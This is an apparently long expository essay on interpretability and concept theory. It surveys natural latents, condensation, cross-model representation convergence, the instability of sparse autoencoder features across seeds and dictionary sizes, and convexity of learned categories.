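The uncertainty about R that remains once you know the mediator is at most the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Her two answers are nearly always the same. On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's answer, so the theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines Carol's answer to within about 0.12 bits. For the two cameras that misread S one time in ten, the bound is 0.47 + 0.47 = 0.94 bits. S has only 1 bit of uncertainty in total, so the theorem is true there but almost uninformative.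 With nine readings from each camera, the bound is about 0.01 bits.

The translation guarantee follows directly. Suppose Alice uses a natural latent and Bob uses any latent variable that mediates between the two parts. Bob's variable determines Alice's because hers is redundant. In the clean version of the coin world, Alice might use S while Bob uses (S, A), and she can get S from his variable by ignoring A. The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse, because S doesn't determine Bob's pair. But if both agents use natural latents, each variable determines the other, so the two are the same apart from the names of their values.

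Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. It mediates trivially, since someone who already knows all of X₁ can't learn more about it from X₂. For the guarantee to hold in this case, Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of each part, which is the definition of redundancy.

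This argument uses an unusual Bob, who memorises one camera's entire record and has no concepts. Alice needs to consider him only if she wants a guarantee that holds for every possible Bob. If she knows something about how the actual Bob works, a category that isn't a natural latent may still translate well. The converse therefore gives no reason to call all other categories bad.

The theorem also doesn't establish that any particular system will learn natural latents, which matters more for judging learned categories. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument that many will. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains its information. A system with limited capacity that needs to predict one part of the world from another therefore has a reason to represent it. A natural latent is also the largest redundant variable, which should suit systems that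 have to keep working when they lose an input. Both points are plausible, but a neural network with spare capacity might well store A along with S.

### What the agents have to agree on

The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the two parts, and it can fail when their predictions differ even slightly. *Natural Abstraction*, an index page on LessWrong, lists a 2024 essay titled *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. Here is a simple example of such a failure. Let X₁ and X₂ each be a string of a million random bits. Alice thinks they are independent. Bob agrees, except that he allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that X₂ is an exact copy of X₁. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. A constant is a perfect natural latent for Alice, but under Bob's beliefs X₂ carries about 1,000 bits of information about X₁ on average (a thousandth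 of a million). His natural latent records whether copying happened and, if so, what the string was. It meets both conditions to within about 0.01 bits, but Alice's constant gives no information about it.

Such cases arise only with very large variables, and with a few coins a disagreement of 0.001 does little harm. But images and long texts are very large variables, and no two trained networks make exactly the same predictions about them.

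A natural latent also may not exist, even with perfect agreement. An exact one exists only if the same quantity can be calculated with certainty from either part, and the parts are independent once you know that quantity. The category "dog" isn't redundant across atoms, because no single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. A single dog isn't a reliable guide to dogs in general either, since it might have three legs. One solution is to use large random groups of dogs as the parts. Each group then gives nearly the same picture of what dogs are like, and once you have that picture, one group should tell you little more about another. "Dog" then meets the conditions approximately, but only because someone chose suitable parts.

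Agreement on the parts is the assumption most likely to bring back Goodman's problem with "grue". Renaming things within a part doesn't change the natural latents. Let X₁ be the emeralds that people examine before time *t* and X₂ the ones examined later. Recording them as grue or bleen instead of green or blue changes none of the entropies, because a reader can translate the record for each part word by word. This is an improvement on the convexity test, whose result depended on the choice of axes. But someone who actually expects all emeralds to be grue makes different predictions about X₂, so the theorem doesn't apply. Those predictions have a natural latent that meets the mediation and redundancy conditions just as well, so the conditions can't be used to tell whose predictions are right.

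Regrouping across the parts is a bigger problem because it can change the natural latent. If one camera sees S and A and another sees S and B, the natural latent is S. If we replace the second camera with a device that reports B and M, where M is whether S and A match, the two parts share M instead, so M becomes the natural latent. We can't rule out M as contrived, because S can equally be defined as whether M and A match. The symmetry between "green" and "grue" therefore reappears in the choice of parts.

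Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate regions of space or stretches of time, although the mathematics doesn't require it. This is still some progress, because two agents who live in the same world can agree about regions more easily than about categories. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski (2026) describes the hope that agents who agree on a few objective things, such as the readings of scientific instruments, should end up sharing many abstract concepts. But Demski also warns, in *Condensation* (2025), that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. The theory therefore needs some initial agreement, which it can turn into a larger one.

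### Condensation

A single natural latent isn't enough when different parts of the world share different things. Suppose one camera sees the coins S, U and A, another sees S, U and B, and a third sees S and C. S alone doesn't explain why the first two cameras' views of U match, and S and U together can't be worked out from what the third camera sees. So no exact natural latent covers all three cameras, even in this simple case.

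Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation handles this case by allowing many latent variables, each tied to a particular set of observations. Demski explains it with the analogy of an information desk. Visitors arrive with questions from a known list, and sometimes ask several at once. The answers are in notebooks, and each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. The clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. Only the total amount of text fetched matters, and the aim is to write and tag the notebooks so that this amount is small for every possible set of questions. In the statistical version of the theory, the questions are variables such as X₁, and the notebooks are latent variables.

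With the original pair of cameras, X₁ = (S, A) and X₂ = (S, B), the number of bits the clerk has to fetch depends on how the information is divided into notebooks. If X₁ and X₂ each have their own 2-bit notebook, the clerk fetches 4 bits for a visitor who asks about both, though the two together contain only 3 bits of information, because S is in both notebooks. If all 3 bits are in a single notebook, the clerk fetches 3 bits for a visitor who asks only about X₁, when 2 would do. The best plan is to give S a notebook with both tags, and A and B a notebook each. The clerk then fetches 2 bits for either question and 3 for both together, which is the least possible. Eisenstat calls an arrangement a perfect condensation when it reaches this minimum for every set of questions. (His usual score also lets a notebook rely on any others that the clerk always fetches along with it, just as a book on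 fluid mechanics can assume differential equations.) The three-camera world has a perfect condensation too, with S tagged for all three cameras, U tagged for two, and one notebook each for A, B and C.

Demski calls the resulting property local relevance, meaning that you can answer typical questions using only small pieces of the stored information. You can tell whether a number is negative by looking for a minus sign, but to judge the quality of a painting you have to look at all of it. An encoding chosen only to minimize total size need not keep the answers to separate questions apart.

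Eisenstat's objectivity theorem is the counterpart of the translation guarantee. It applies to two perfect condensations of the same questions. If you choose a set of questions and collect, from each condensation, every notebook tagged with at least those questions, the two collections contain the same information, so each determines the other. The material may still be divided differently among the notebooks in each collection.

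For imperfect condensations, the theorem gives error bounds, but whether these are small enough to be useful depends on further conditions. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) gives one set of conditions under which they are. Roughly, each observation must depend on few latent variables, each latent variable must be reconstructible from a moderately large share of the observations it affects, and the latent variables must leave little dependence unexplained. If different latent variables also affect clearly different sets of observations, the latent variables in the two condensations pair off one to one. Otherwise, a small group of latent variables in one condensation determines each latent variable in the other.

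Eisenstat acknowledges that these conditions are too strict for many interesting cases. For example, a picture of a tree might have one latent variable for the tree's overall shape and another for a single branch. The two variables separate only if the branch is much smaller than the tree, so that you can estimate the overall shape without looking at the branch. His worked example that meets the conditions is a set of dice with unknown biases, where each observation combines a few rolls. He asks for less artificial examples.

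Some sets of questions have no perfect condensation. Demski traces this to interaction information, which can be negative. Suppose three questions ask for the value of coin S, the value of coin A, and whether they match. Each answer contains 1 bit. Any two answers determine the third, so two or three answers together contain 2 bits, and a perfect library holds 2 bits in all. A visitor with any two questions needs the whole library, so no notebook can serve only one question. But a visitor who asks only about S should need just 1 bit, so the other bit must be in a notebook tagged for A and the match but not for S. The same argument applies to each question, so the library would need three separate bits, but it holds only two.

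A natural latent contains only what the parts have in common, whereas a condensation also keeps private details such as A and B, in notebooks with a single tag. It also describes a whole hierarchy of categories at once, which seems closer to how a mind represents "animal", "dog" and "poodle". But it gives a less convincing reason for anyone to organise information this way. If visitors only ever asked one question at a time, separate notebooks for X₁ and X₂ would be exactly as efficient as the version that shares S. Shared categories help only because visitors can ask several questions together and the clerk must fetch every tagged notebook. Demski finds these rules artificial, and also points out that the theory leaves out the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and wants a theory of what agents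 can share, without one correct way of representing the world. The mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect that difference yet, because it too picks out a correct set of latent variables whenever its conditions hold.

### Tests on trained networks

No published test appears to have checked whether the variables inside a trained neural network satisfy mediation and redundancy. Condensation has had one informal trial, in which *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) computed its score for features from a tiny four-layer language model and from GPT-2 small. Kirchner broke down the model's activations on 50,000 short windows of text using an SAE, principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions along which activations vary most), and random directions as a control. Kirchner then turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable and tagged it with the token positions it correlated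 with. The score was the number of bits the features saved compared with storing every token separately.

On artificial data with seven planted categories, the SAE got 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score. It scored best when Kirchner counted each feature as on for 15 per cent of inputs, the true frequency of the planted categories. On the openings of simple children's stories, the SAE beat PCA and PCA beat the random directions, though by smaller margins. The SAE's top feature on the stories responded to "once upon a time there was a", which gives information about nearly every word in the window.

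PCA won clearly on another task, in which GPT-2 had to detect a repeated word in the prompt. The shared information was which of 50 words had been repeated. Both methods were limited to four yes-or-no features. Each SAE feature responded to a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", which left the other words uncovered. Each PCA feature loosely covered about a fifth of the words, and together the PCA features carried more information. When Kirchner cut the list to eight words, PCA's lead shrank. So a method scores higher when its features have the same form as the shared information, and SAEs don't automatically have an advantage.

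On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing the tokens separately. Kirchner suspects this is because the text was divided into parts by word position. Stories tend to open the same way, but the seventh word in one random passage has no particular relation to the seventh word in another. Phrases or clauses might be better parts. If the score on ordinary text depends so heavily on how a researcher divides the text, a poor score can't show that the model's categories are poor.

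The trial also didn't test the objectivity theorem itself, as Kirchner acknowledges. It ranked methods by score, but it didn't check whether two sets of features that both score well contain the same categories. Kirchner proposes training two SAEs from different random starting points and comparing their features.

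## Would another model or another analysis find the same categories?

Kirchner's proposed comparison of two SAEs would test whether the same categories recur. A trained network depends partly on accidents, such as its random starting values and the order of its training data. A category that exists only because of one such accident probably won't appear in another run, so a category that appears in both runs probably has a cause that they share.

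Two models might share a category because the world is divided that way, because they learned from the same text, or because the researcher's method produces that kind of category from almost anything. Finding the category in both models doesn't show which of these is the cause.

Training a second model tests whether the data and the task lead to the category, while analysing the same model twice tests whether the analysis is reliable. Either kind of agreement can occur without the other. Two models could have identical categories even if an unreliable method describes them differently each time, and a very rigid method could find the same categories in two models that have little in common.

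### Comparing models that share no axes

Researchers compare two models by how they arrange the same inputs. They can't compare the activations number by number, because the 50th number in one model has no particular relation to the 50th in the other. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give the vision model photographs and the language model their captions.

Neighbour overlap is a local measure. For each input *i*, the researcher lists the *k* other inputs whose activations are closest to it in model A, and does the same in model B. With *n* inputs, the score is the average share of the two lists that matches:

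$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure. For each model, the researcher shifts the activations so that their average is zero, then makes a table K of the dot products between every pair of inputs. CKA compares the two tables:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B\rangle}{\lVert K_A\rVert\,\lVert K_B\rVert}$$

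The numerator multiplies matching entries in the tables and adds up the results, and the denominator rescales the score so that 1 means the tables are proportional. Rotating or enlarging one model's whole space doesn't change the score.

The two measures can give different results. Suppose model A places six words on a line, with "dog" and "wolf" at 0 and 1, "car" and "truck" at 10 and 11, and "rose" and "tulip" at 20 and 21. Model B swaps the vehicles and the flowers. Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for *k* = 1 is perfect. But CKA is only about 0.25, because animals are closer to vehicles in model A and closer to flowers in model B.

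### Plato, Aristotle and the size of the models

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and text would be like shadows of the same world, so good enough models of either should develop similar representations. The main evidence was that the neighbour overlap between vision and language models increased with the language model's ability.

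*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more similar. One reason is width, the number of dimensions in a model's activations. When there are many more dimensions than inputs, random activations are almost at right angles to one another. Each model's table then shows every input as similar to itself and unrelated to the rest, so the two tables match even if the models have nothing in common. For unrelated models, CKA therefore grows with the ratio of width to number of inputs, which ranged from 0.19 to 8 in this comparison. For *k* neighbours among *n* inputs, the neighbour overlap expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width, which is about 1 per cent when *k* is 10 and *n* is 1,024.

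The other reason is that researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 chances of a lucky match, and deeper models give more.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each photograph had a random partner, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles give a threshold τ that unrelated models would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

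$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14. If the threshold is 0.45, the corrected score is zero.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive to the distances between close neighbours showed no agreement after correction. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on how near. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, since models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

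Two replies soon challenged this conclusion. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues pointed out that the comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. They found each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links shared by the two trees in each pair of models. After the correction, this overlap was still above chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size.

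They then gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. At their loosest setting, a 10 per cent disagreement leaves 91 per cent of the weight, and at a setting ten times stricter it leaves 39 per cent. Stricter settings must lower the scores, so the drop isn't informative. But the tendency for larger models to agree more also faded, both for neighbours and for trees. You and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, at every scale, but much less on the distances between them.

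In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (October 2026) found that the tree measure, which is meant to be global, mostly repeats the local one. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and in their vision–language pairs these links made up about 88 per cent of those that the two trees shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this agreement grew with model size.

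They also questioned the correction. CKA's chance level is higher for layers whose activations vary along many directions, so the threshold for a best-of-all-layers score depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance level. If this level grows with model size faster than the real score does, the correction can reverse a genuine trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose the middle or last layers in advance, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. Two of these families had only three sizes each, which is too few to establish a trend. Still, these results make the disappearance of global convergence look doubtful, and I'd treat the question as open.

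The neighbour result has weaknesses too. Shi and colleagues found that overlap at the middle layers of BLOOMZ models rose with model size when they prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, by clipping extreme values and then scaling every vector to length one. Without the clipping, overlap fell with size, and the correlation went from 0.84 to −0.92. A widespread reversal like this would refute the Aristotelian hypothesis, but this one comes from a single model family at one depth.

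The amount of agreement is also small. When each image's ten nearest neighbours came from a collection of 256 images, the median overlap between vision and language models was 9.1%, compared with 3.9% expected by chance. With 16,384 images, it was 0.85%, compared with 0.06% by chance. A larger collection contains closer matches for each image, so the ten nearest neighbours test finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues had taken a similar drop as evidence that the models share only coarse structure, while Shi and colleagues attribute it at least partly to this change of scale. Both explanations could be right, because two models might both separate dogs from trucks but disagree about which two photographs of beagles are most alike. By contrast, copies of one language model that started from different random seeds kept nearly the same overlap as the collection grew.

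### From shared neighbours to shared categories

Even perfect neighbour overlap wouldn't tell us which categories the models have, but Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest how shared categories could produce such overlap. In their statistical model, each object has a short list of attributes, such as "animal" and "furry", which is the same for every network. Each network has its own directions and strengths for those attributes, plus some noise. Objects with many attributes in common are therefore near each other in every good network, but the exact distances vary. This would explain why networks agree more on which objects are neighbours than on the distances between them.

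If this is right, an SAE that recovers the attributes should make different models look more alike. Bangachev and colleagues found that SAE features from different models typically matched better than the original activations did. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones. The disagreement shrank roughly as one over the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have about half the disagreement. Some disagreement between models therefore probably comes from having too few examples rather than from learning different categories.

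Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that no amount of agreement can establish what a representation is about. They use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in bad light triggers the same internal state as a dog, we need a reason to say that the state represents dogs and was triggered by mistake, rather than that it represents dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Two models that make the same mistake, such as two classifiers that learned "animal on snow" instead of "wolf", would agree perfectly. Landau and Keren think that what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it, which similarity scores don't measure.

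### Shared data and shared tasks

Much of the agreement between models may come from their training data. People wrote the text and supplied many of the labels and captions, so two models that both have a category for "chair" may have got it from the same people.

Some of the vision models compared above learned from images without labels or captions, so they can't have copied the word "chair". This is some evidence against the crudest version of the objection. But people took the photographs, and they tend to photograph whole objects that interest them. The test inputs were also pictures with human captions. A better test would compare a language model with a network trained on data that people hadn't selected, such as recordings from a fixed sensor. If the two shared more categories than chance would predict, human selection couldn't be the whole explanation. Until there are such tests,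 agreement between today's models is decent evidence that a category isn't an accident of one training run, but much weaker evidence that it is a natural kind.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader alternative. An animal's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to humans, but they can't see red. A neural network has an Umwelt too, which depends on its data, architecture and objective. On this view, systems learn similar categories to the extent that these constraints overlap. A network for recognising dog breeds and a network for detecting tumours should learn different categories, and the difference wouldn't mean that either had failed.

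The Platonic and Umwelt hypotheses both allow for shared categories, so finding more of them won't settle the dispute. The hypotheses disagree about the categories that models don't share. If there is one best representation of reality, departures from it should look like noise or incomplete learning and shrink as models improve. If Bosch and colleagues are right, many differences should be systematic and useful. As examples, they cite image classifiers, which tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape, and mantis shrimp, which have sixteen types of light receptor, compared with three in humans.

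These examples count against a strong Platonic view, though its supporters can reply that it applies only to systems with enough data and capacity. They would have more difficulty explaining differences that depended on the training task and persisted as models grew. Almost any two systems share some constraint, so supporters of the Umwelt view can always find one after the fact to explain why the systems agree. To test that view, researchers would need to measure how much the systems' data and objectives overlap first, then predict from that how closely the systems will agree. The view would be less plausible if models with very different objectives and data agreed as closely as models with similar ones.

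Controlled experiments suggest that two models can agree on which inputs are more alike without agreeing on how alike they are. Shi and colleagues studied a small mathematical world in which two learners had different objectives but the same relationships to learn. With about 17 billion examples, the learners ranked all the distances among eight test inputs identically in 94 of 96 pairs of runs. But because their objectives differed, the distances themselves continued to differ however much data the learners received.

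Some differences between models don't reflect the data or the task. If one layer doubles its values along one direction and the next layer halves the weight it gives that direction, the network's outputs stay the same but the distances between its representations change. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple linear autoencoders that could differ in this way. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs trained at each finite sample size met the study's standard for agreement on CKA, even with more data. With the penalty, pairs met it reliably from about 4,000 examples. So a low score on a global measure such as CKA can result just from differences that don't affect the outputs and that training left unconstrained.

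### Does a larger dictionary find the same units?

Analyzing a single model repeatedly avoids these uncertainties about data and tasks, because the model stays fixed. If an SAE finds the model's own categories, another SAE should find them too. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions), complete (nothing is missing), and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones).

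One reason to doubt that the categories are unique is feature splitting, where one SAE latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a large dictionary. For example, earlier research found that a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. This might be harmless if larger dictionaries only added detail. To test whether that is all they do, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, which moves latents between dictionaries of different sizes.

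An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its latents, so researchers can add one latent from a large SAE to a small one and measure how the error changes. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the small SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the small SAE already had that information, and the sum now includes it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and they can use it to replace its counterparts in the small SAE instead of adding it. Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers classified latents by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions scaled to length one. For GPT-2, they treated a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

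An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that had no close match in an SAE with 768. One of them responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error increased by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, not just less detailed. Novel latents appeared at every increase in size tested up to 12,288, and the error was still falling at 98,304, so there is no sign of a size at which the list of categories would be complete.

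Some of the reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. The larger dictionary had combined categories, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain why with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

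Both dictionaries can reconstruct every input perfectly, but training pushes towards the one with nine latents. Suppose the colour and shape directions are at right angles and each has strength 1. With six latents, a blue square has a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. With a single "blue square" latent, the penalty is about 1.41, because the combined vector has length √2. Replacing "blue" and "square" with latents for their combinations therefore reduces the penalty, if the dictionary has room for them. Yet the six-latent dictionary describes the network more simply. It also has separate latents for "blue" and "triangle", which the nine-latent dictionary lacks, so it can handle a blue triangle even if none appeared in the training data.

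Leask and colleagues tested this by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the directions of another SAE's latents. They used 49,152 latents from GPT-2 and allowed 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each original latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for a rugby latent included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the original latent from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by guessing.

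This is good evidence that many latents aren't atomic, though the decomposition is rough. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" contains a good deal besides its listed parts. The meta-latents may not be atomic either, because a meta-SAE is also trained with a sparsity constraint, which favours combining features. Its latents resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

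### Does a different random seed find the same units?

Changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights, is a stricter test than changing the dictionary size, because the researcher still asks for the same number of features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its SAE training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement between seeds.

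Researchers trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, then used an algorithm to match the latents in one SAE with those in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared the encoders or the decoders, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times. By this measure, 42 per cent of latents were shared for SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the small model Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

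Training more SAEs raised the share of latents with a match only slowly. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description was good at predicting when it fired. The latent it was paired with in another SAE responded to characters inside words. Anyone who had trained only that other SAE might have concluded that the model had no category for those citations.

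Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than top-k SAEs did. This helps to explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries, had found over 90 per cent overlap. Larger dictionaries lowered agreement and longer training raised it. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so some of the agreement within that collection comes from the shared seed.

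The disagreement is less serious if the latents that disappear have little effect. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and estimated that a latent reappeared about 75 per cent of the time on average. Most latents recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The average is much higher than 42 or 30 per cent, but the researchers used a different model and dictionary and compared only decoder directions.

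Removing the stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The ratio was chosen because unstable latents fire less often. The unstable latents also tended to have narrower descriptions. "Substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases or broader meanings.

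Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable latents aren't just noise. Any point on a flat map can be described by its distance north and east, or by its distance north-east and north-west. Two SAEs that used different axes would share no directions but would still describe the same map. The unstable latents from different runs do seem to occupy similar regions in this way. However, these regions have an effective size of roughly 60 per cent of the available dimensions, so even unrelated regions of that size would overlap considerably.

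Their artificial data are more convincing, because they knew the true features. When the true features lay in a space with few dimensions, SAEs found the space but not the individual features. So two SAEs can disagree even when a correct set of features exists.

Researchers have since tried to make SAEs more consistent across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs and built a new SAE from the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. *Aligned Training* (2026) requires the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to equal 1, and reports much better agreement across seeds for two types of SAE. It also reports that an earlier method, archetypal SAEs, had seemed stable only because its runs shared their starting weights.

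That last case shows why agreement between analyses can't be the only goal. A method that ignored the model and always returned the same list of directions would be perfectly consistent. A more consistent SAE is an improvement only if it also does well on tests that don't measure consistency. The pooled SAE did so to some extent, remaining competitive on a standard set of interpretability benchmarks, although those benchmarks are noisy.

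### One correct decomposition or several

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would list every feature in a model, which might let them verify, for example, that it will never lie. But the evidence from dictionary sizes and seeds strongly suggests that no single SAE will give a complete list. If an SAE has no latent for deception, the model may lack that category, or it may have one that a different SAE would find.

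The model may still have a correct decomposition. The artificial data show that an SAE can miss one that exists, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation between seeds to the training loss, which has many separate low points where training can stop. Someone who believes in canonical units can therefore reasonably blame the SAEs. They could also cite the translation guarantee for natural latents, though nobody has shown that it applies to SAEs.

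Williams and colleagues instead defend explanatory pluralism, the view that a network can have several good decompositions and that we should judge each by the purpose it serves. In the example of colours and shapes, six latents are better if we want to know whether the model represents blue, and nine if we want to know whether it treats blue squares specially.

Pluralism fits the present evidence better, but it shouldn't excuse a poor method. An SAE that misses "make sure" is incomplete, whatever its user wanted. Two dictionaries may differ only because of their seeds, and then we can't use the researcher's purpose to choose between them. A pluralist therefore still needs some kind of recurrence, perhaps of the conclusions instead of the units. For example, in *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, matched latents from different seeds had an average similarity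 of only about 0.35, but the measure of where causal effects were concentrated stayed stable across separately trained networks.

The search for one decomposition would look misguided if several methods each gave stable, accurate but different units, and the best choice depended on the task. Pluralism would look less attractive if methods with different training losses, seeds and dictionary sizes converged on the same units, and those units worked better than the alternatives at most tasks. The network's own computation could also favour one decomposition. If later layers respond to blue in the same way whether it comes with a square or a circle, the six-latent dictionary describes something about the computation that the nine-latent one leaves out.

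## Must a good category have sharp boundaries?

Two SAEs could learn the same "starts with S" latent and both miss "short", so a category that recurs across SAEs can still have the wrong boundaries. A good category doesn't need sharp boundaries, which put every input clearly in or out. Many everyday categories have blurred boundaries and work well, and some features with perfectly sharp boundaries are bad.

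### Robins, penguins and pumpkins

On the classical view, a category is defined by conditions that are each necessary for membership and together sufficient. For example, a square is a flat figure with four equal straight sides and four right angles. Anything that meets these conditions is a square, and no square is more of a square than another. The category "starts with S" also fits this view well.

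In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people don't treat most everyday categories this way. They rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. In 1978, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people whether various things belonged to a category. People agreed about the clear cases but not about others, such as whether a pumpkin is a fruit, and some gave a different answer when asked again a month later. (Shani and colleagues later used both sets of results to compare human categories with those of language models.)

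Typicality can vary even within a category that has an exact boundary. A penguin is an untypical bird, but it is definitely a bird. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although every whole number is either odd or even. The disagreement about pumpkins, unlike differences in typicality, does suggest that some boundaries are unclear. Likewise, if a feature fires more weakly on penguins than on robins, this doesn't show that the model treats penguins as borderline birds.

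### Convex regions

Gärdenfors's proposal that natural categories are convex allows for both typicality and boundaries. Stated exactly, it requires every point

$$t x + (1-t) y, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

on the line between two members *x* and *y* to be a member too. For example, if "comfortable" covers room temperatures from 18 to 24 degrees, it is convex. "Uncomfortable" isn't, because 10 and 32 degrees are both uncomfortable but the halfway point, 21, is not. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes how Gärdenfors builds larger concepts from such regions. "Apple" combines a region of colours, a region of shapes and a region of tastes, with weights for how much each matters. Narrower categories lie inside broader ones, as sky blue lies inside blue.

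Sorting by prototypes produces convex regions. Suppose you remember one typical blue and one typical green, at 0 and 10 on a scale of hues, and give each new hue the name of the nearer one. Everything below 5 is then blue. Hues farther from 0 are less typical blues, but the boundary at 5 is still sharp.

Membership itself can also be graded. *Formalising and Learning a Quantum Model of Concepts* (2023) gives the matching condition, quasi-concavity. If C(*x*) is the degree to which *x* belongs to the category, then

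$$C\big(t x + (1-t) y\big) \ge \min\big(C(x),\, C(y)\big)$$

A convex category can fade out gradually, but membership can't dip in the middle. If 19 degrees has a membership of 0.7 in the category "comfortable" and 23 degrees has 0.9, then 21 degrees must have at least 0.7. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) notes that the most typical members also form a convex region of their own.

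Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested whether networks trained to handle photographs, wrist movements, spoken digits, newsgroup posts and images of blood cells have convex categories. In one test, they took two inputs that a network put in the same class and picked ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their activations. They fed each point through the remaining layers and counted how many the network still put in that class. In the other test, they linked each input to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path along these links between two members of a class, and measured how much of the path stayed inside the class. A crescent-shaped class could pass the second test, because the path can follow the curve, but fail the first.

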